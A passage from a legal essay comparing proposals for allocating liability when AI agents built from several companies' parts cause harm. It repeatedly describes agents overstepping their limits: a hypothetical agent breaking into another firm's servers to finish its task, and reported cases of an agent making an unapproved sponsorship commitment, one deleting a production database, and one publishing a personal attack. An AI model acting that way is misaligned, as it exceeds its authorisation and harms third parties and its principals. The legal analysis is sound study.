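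Joint control under the GDPR is an obvious candidate to fill this gap because it makes companies responsible based on their actual influence. But it covers only personal data and would have to change before it could help Z recover its lost business.

### Joint control without personal data

The following test adapts the doctrine to harm of any kind. It is an original proposal, and no court or legislature has adopted it.

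A company is jointly responsible for harm done by an AI agent if it helped decide the agent's purpose or the essential means by which the agent acted. The company is responsible only for the stages it influenced.

For an agent, the essential means would be which systems and accounts it can reach, what it may do there, which steps need a person's approval, and how it behaves when something blocks its task. The choice of programming language would not be one of them.

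Under the GDPR, a controller determines the purposes *and* means of processing, whereas under this test either is enough. Y and the model developer want only a fee from D's booking, so requiring both would usually leave D alone responsible for a model it could not train and software it did not write.

Article 82's rules on full compensation and recourse would carry over, along with its exemption for a company that proves it was not in any way responsible.

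The test identifies who is responsible but not what they must have done wrong. Article 82 applies when a company has infringed the GDPR, but there is no equivalent list of duties for harm in general. If Z had to prove carelessness, it would recover nothing when everyone had taken reasonable care. The application below therefore assumes strict liability, a choice separate from the test itself.

### Who would owe Z money?

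In the employer variant, D decided its staff should have an agent, gave the agent access to files at Z and did not require anyone to approve its steps. D would be responsible for the break-in, because the agent broke in to finish D's task. Y would also be responsible, because it chose the model and the browser and left the approval check to the model.

The model developer had no say in what D used the agent for, but its training shaped how the model weighs a user's instruction against an unfinished task, and so how the agent behaves when something blocks it. The developer could object that it trained the model for every customer and never thought about D. That might reduce its share of the cost, but it is a weak reason to excuse the developer entirely, because no other company could have trained the model differently.

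The browser provider made none of these decisions. It gave every customer the same ability to click and type, so the test would not cover it. That might change if it had sold Y a feature for getting past websites' barriers against automated visitors.

Z could therefore claim its $100,000 from D, Y or the model developer. The limit by stages would matter if the harm continued. Suppose Y's software kept copies of the exposed files in a memory shared between customers, and another customer's agent published them a month later. If D had no say in what Y stored, D would not be responsible for this second leak.

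### Accidents have no purpose

The main objection to extending the doctrine is that joint controllers decide to do something together, but nobody decided to break into Z's servers. The test depends on the purpose of the agent's work rather than the purpose of the accident, which only partly avoids this objection.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already does something similar for people who act together. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, draws on an American rule that makes people liable for acting under a common design, or for substantially helping someone else breach a duty. For example, two drivers who race on a public road may both be liable when one hits a pedestrian, although neither wanted a crash. The comparison is imperfect because racing on a public road is wrong in itself, unlike booking a training course.

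Yao would look in the agent's log for the point at which it left its authorised task. He discusses a case that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

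For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the two shared or a route the agent chose without presenting it for approval. The translated test would add the question of who let the agent make expensive promises without confirmation. This would also implicate the agent's supplier, even though Heyneman alone had decided what the agent was for.

A second objection is that a company can influence a stage without causing the harm. When companies process personal data unlawfully, the processing is itself the infringement, so anyone who shaped it had some part in the wrong. With other kinds of harm, a company's decision may have made no difference, for example if Y chose between two models that were equally likely to break into Z's servers.

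Y could try to escape liability for that choice by proving this, but it would rarely succeed, because nobody can reliably repeat the event with the other model. The test would therefore sometimes make a company pay for harm it did not cause. Making Z prove causation would avoid that mistake but leave Z uncompensated more often. Putting the burden on the companies seems better because they have most of the records, but this is a choice about who should bear the loss when evidence is missing, and it does not make the result more accurate.

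The test would also revive the complaint that joint control covers too many parties. Replacing "and" with "or" strengthens that complaint, and courts would have to examine each stage of an agent's run before they could answer it.

### Choosing one company in advance

Several rival proposals avoid this work by naming a company that must answer first. The deployer is the simplest choice. Reed and colleagues argue that a regulated business must remain primarily responsible for its agent. The business cannot control everything the agent does, but it governs the service in which the agent acts on its behalf.

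Their argument concerns duties to regulators, but it is also a reasonable basis for compensation, because a victim can often find out who the agent was working for. Kolt cites a similar principle from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI agent. If D had to answer first, it could not reduce its liability to strangers by replacing a human assistant with Y's software.

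However, Reed and colleagues admit that current regulation already makes such businesses liable for risks they can neither understand nor control. The rule also fails in the original Singapore case, because Alice was booking for herself and there was no deployer.

The orchestrator is present in both versions, so a court could apply Srinivasan's optional presumption that it is primarily responsible. She also wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions and output, and an identity standard that ties each agent to its developer. Without these, she argues, courts have no basis for dividing fault.

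Regulation can discourage companies from keeping such records. Reed and colleagues warn that careful monitoring creates evidence that a company knew about a problem, so companies may prefer not to know. If Y were presumed responsible, ignorance would not help it, and it would have its own reason to keep records because it would need them to prove that another company was responsible.

Burgess also centers responsibility on the coordinating software. He thinks it should shield users from harm and fix any problems involving outsiders. But he leaves final responsibility with the user, so Alice could end up bearing part of the cost, unlike under Srinivasan's presumption.

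Both proposals require a court to identify the orchestrator. That is easy for Alice's agent, but harder when customers configure their own agents or when one coordinating agent delegates work to another.

### A group that pays first and argues later

If the law makes a group of companies strictly liable and names one to pay first, it needs a way to choose that company. IMDA's working group suggested looking at financial strength or closeness to the harm. In Alice's case, these criteria could point to different companies, because the model developer is probably the richest while Y supplied the agent.

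*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that under product liability law, every company in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the companies then sort out who ultimately pays. It adds that the blurred roles in general-purpose AI make it harder to settle who pays.

The law on self-driving cars offers another model. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that causes an accident while driving itself pays the victim and may then claim from whoever was responsible. According to a policy brief by the think tank interface, the later Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. But a car can be traced to an insurer by its number plate, whereas Z may not even know whose agent broke in.

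Some members of the Singapore group feared that strict liability would drive companies out of some markets, because harm from agents can spread widely. They also worried that users would become careless, and that companies would have less reason to invest in testing if the law treated them the same whether or not they had done so. Others replied that even careful companies knew their agents were unpredictable when they released them.

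The group discussed how a legislator could limit the rule by restricting it to high-risk uses or consumer products, capping the amount, or covering only losses within one or two steps of the agent's action. A limit of one step might cover Z's downtime but exclude the money that Z's customers later lost to identity thieves. Restricting the rule to high-risk uses would probably exclude the whole case, since nobody would have classed a booking assistant as high-risk.

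### Ability to prevent and ability to pay

Kolt would allocate liability according to each company's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A court would look at what each company knew (from safety tests, for example), whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it had.

Kolt prefers this to basing liability on the control a company actually exercised, which would let a company reduce its liability by supervising its agent less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly favours placing liability on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. It adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, a party that bears none of the liability will invest too little in prevention.

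But the company best able to prevent harm may not be the one best able to pay for it. Y could perhaps have added an approval check for a few thousand dollars, while the model developer could easily pay Z's whole loss. Courts would also have to examine every company's finances and technical abilities after each accident. And a company that hired more safety engineers could face more liability under this rule, because it would be better able to prevent harm.

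Kolt notices a similar problem with requiring more care from agents built for a specialised field. Large developers might avoid building them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less safe.

### Reaching up the supply chain

Reed and colleagues want regulators to deal with suppliers as well as with the businesses that use agents. One way regulators can do this is through the contracts between them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, requires regulated firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give it access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that this requirement led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms.

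Another way is to regulate the supplier directly. The British Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The company must then submit annual self-assessments and take part in tests. The largest model developers could become candidates once banks depend on their models.

These duties could prevent failures that no single bank would notice, but they would not compensate victims. Reed and colleagues also expect governments to object when another country regulates their companies, and developers may face contradictory rules from many regulators. The duties would help little with Alice's booking, because arranging a course is not a regulated activity.

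Other writers want liability itself to reach the model developer. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for strict liability by comparing the development of the most advanced AI to blasting or keeping a tiger. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous because they are uncommon and can cause great harm even when people take care.

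This comparison suits a model that can break into servers better than ordinary office software. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil expects harm from AI to be traceable, though not perfectly, to particular systems and the people who develop and deploy them. He is probably right that the model involved can be identified, but research on tracing failures suggests that it is much harder to identify which component was at fault.

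Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, disagrees. According to *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he thinks different liability rules in each American state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law, because the norms of AI are still forming. Both are stronger objections to negligence rules that vary by state than to a single national rule of strict liability, which would not depend on norms of careful conduct.

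The legal scholar Maarten Herbosch takes a more modest position. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises his argument that AI agents require targeted refinements of tort law rather than an overhaul. He sees special problems only with complex systems and with systems that benefit third parties. An agent assembled from several companies' parts would often count as complex, so his view still leaves room for a special rule on such agents.

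### The proposals compared

The table shows how each proposal would apply to Z's loss in the employer variant, assuming strict liability under the translated test and under the rules that make the deployer, a group or the developer pay.

| Proposal | Does the victim recover? | Does whoever could prevent the harm bear its cost? | Is it reasonably cheap to apply? | Does it catch companies without real influence? |
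|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated test of joint control | Yes, if any responsible company can pay | Largely, if recourse works | No, courts must examine each stage | Seldom, but borderline cases are likely |
| Deployer answers first | Only if D can pay | Partly, since D sets access but cannot fix the model | Yes | Sometimes, such as a small buyer of a standard product |
| Orchestrator presumed responsible | Only if Y can pay or Z can prove another company's liability | Often, since Y can add safeguards | Yes, unless Y disputes the presumption | Seldom |
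| Liability follows ability to prevent and to pay | Probably, since the rule favours solvent companies | Only if the same company can do both | No, courts must compare abilities and finances | Possibly a rich company with little influence |
| Group strictly liable, one pays first | Yes, and soonest | Only after the group divides the cost | Cheap for Z, expensive for the group | Yes, if the list is too broad |
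| Regulators' duties reach suppliers | No | Partly, through compliance costs and fines | No, regulators need scarce expertise | Seldom, if regulators choose suppliers carefully |
| Model developer strictly liable | Yes, if Z can identify the model and the developer can pay | For faults in the model, but not for bad permissions | Yes, once Z knows the model | No, but the developer may pay for others' mistakes |

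The rules that compensate Z soonest are cheap partly because they postpone the hardest question, which is how the companies should divide the cost. Contractual caps can prevent a fair division, so a legislator who wanted the company that pays first to recover the right amount from the others would have to restrict those caps.

Regulators' duties are the only proposal that cannot compensate Z, but they can apply before an accident. They could be combined with any of the other rules.

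*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, suggests that juries are unlikely to invent fault for an innocent AI company just to ensure that the victim gets paid. Critics of joint and several liability may fear that juries would do this when the company is rich. The study also found that mock jurors shift part of the blame for an AI system's failure to its user. If each party owed only its own share, the victim could lose the user's share whenever the user was unable to pay.

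The study therefore proposes joint and several liability for negligent users and the companies that deploy generative AI. Nevada and Oregon similarly keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms, such as toxic spills in Nevada, though they generally limit each careless party to its own share. The study's evidence concerns American juries, so it is less informative about countries where judges divide the loss.

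### Model developers, including open-source ones

A model developer's mistake can affect far more people than any one customer's mistake. Singhal (2026) explains in *The Conscience Fallacy* that a systematic flaw in a model reaches every deployment at once unless something downstream catches it. Developers also write the principles that guide their models and the thresholds that trigger further safeguards, so they decide in advance which risks to tolerate.

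Gardhouse and colleagues add that some protections work better inside the model. For example, changing one model prevents forbidden content more reliably than asking every orchestrator to build its own filter. A tendency to override instructions is probably also more reliably fixed in the model, and liability would give the developer a reason to fix it for everyone.

The best argument for giving the model's developer less responsibility is that the model is only one part of the agent. Singhal cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system, not of any single component. If D lets an agent delete its accounts without any backup, training the model better is an expensive way to make up for that decision.

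Open-source developers have a stronger claim to lenient treatment. They cannot control how others adapt the model or withdraw it from people who have downloaded it, and a volunteer may earn nothing from its use.

The developer chose to release a model it could not withdraw. A large company may also give a model away to win customers for its other products. A sensible rule might hold commercial developers responsible for dangerous flaws that the model had at release, but not for changes that others made later. Volunteers could have a broader exemption, as they do under the EU's product liability law.

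### Tool providers, large and small

Tool providers can limit the damage an agent does even if they do not know what it is trying to do. A database service can require confirmation before deleting everything, and a payment service can set a spending limit. IMDA mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards. After such an incident, it is fair to ask whether the database needed to accept that command from software without a further check.

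*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes letting certified agents act on users' accounts. The platform hosting those accounts would be responsible for carelessness in its basic authentication or interface security, and for arbitrarily excluding certified agents. The second responsibility is useful because a platform that fears liability may otherwise block every agent, including safe ones.

The case for giving tool providers less responsibility is that a tool usually receives one command at a time. To tell whether an agent is making a booking or breaking into a system, the browser provider might have to collect much more information about its customers' work, which would somewhat reduce their privacy.

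Small tool makers have even less ability to do this. Suppose a two-person company sells a file converter for $5 a month. If it owed the whole $100,000 because an agent had used the converter correctly during a break-in, it would probably go bankrupt or stop serving agents. The company should still answer for a converter that leaks files or has dangerous default settings, but there is little reason to make it answer for someone else's plan.

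### Orchestrators

The orchestrator can test the assembled agent and place an approval check outside the model. IMDA's group noted that the degree of autonomy is a design choice, as when a supplier gives an agent a web-browsing tool. Y earns money by offering that autonomy, so Y can't easily treat the resulting risk as someone else's responsibility.

Under *Delegation Rights*, the company that provides the agent would be responsible for actions the user did not authorise, for missing logs and for misleading claims about compliance. Alice's break-in is a good example of an unauthorised action, because she had told the agent to ask her first.

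Y's best defence is that it may be a small company between a powerful developer and customers it cannot supervise. The developer may change the model without explaining exactly how. If the law presumes Y is responsible for everything, large developers may have even less reason to share what they know. The presumption would be fairer if the developer also had to disclose its test results and records whenever Y disputed responsibility.

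Customers can also do much of the orchestrator's work. If D switched off Y's approval check and connected ten tools of its own, it would be odd to treat Y as the main author of the resulting agent.

### Deployers

D chose to give this work to an agent and expected to save money. It could have limited the agent to a few websites, kept it away from sensitive files or not used it at all. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule could apply to those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

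A deployer should not be able to avoid responsibility by saying that nobody made the decision. The Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the data protection authority rejected that argument.

The case for holding a deployer more responsible is especially strong when it gives an agent broad freedom and then fails to supervise it. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after his project rejected its code. Yao writes that the agent's operator had reportedly allowed it to write blog posts and had not reviewed this one before publication. Even an operator who did not understand the model could have seen that publishing without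 review was risky.

A small business that buys a standard product, by contrast, may have no access to the model's test results and no choice about how the agent stores its memories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that the person who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval system that caused the error is not. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

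The deployer's responsibility should therefore grow with the choices it has. If D could set detailed permissions and ignored them, it should bear a substantial part of Z's loss. If Y offered only an on-off switch, D's share should be much smaller, although D still switched the agent on.
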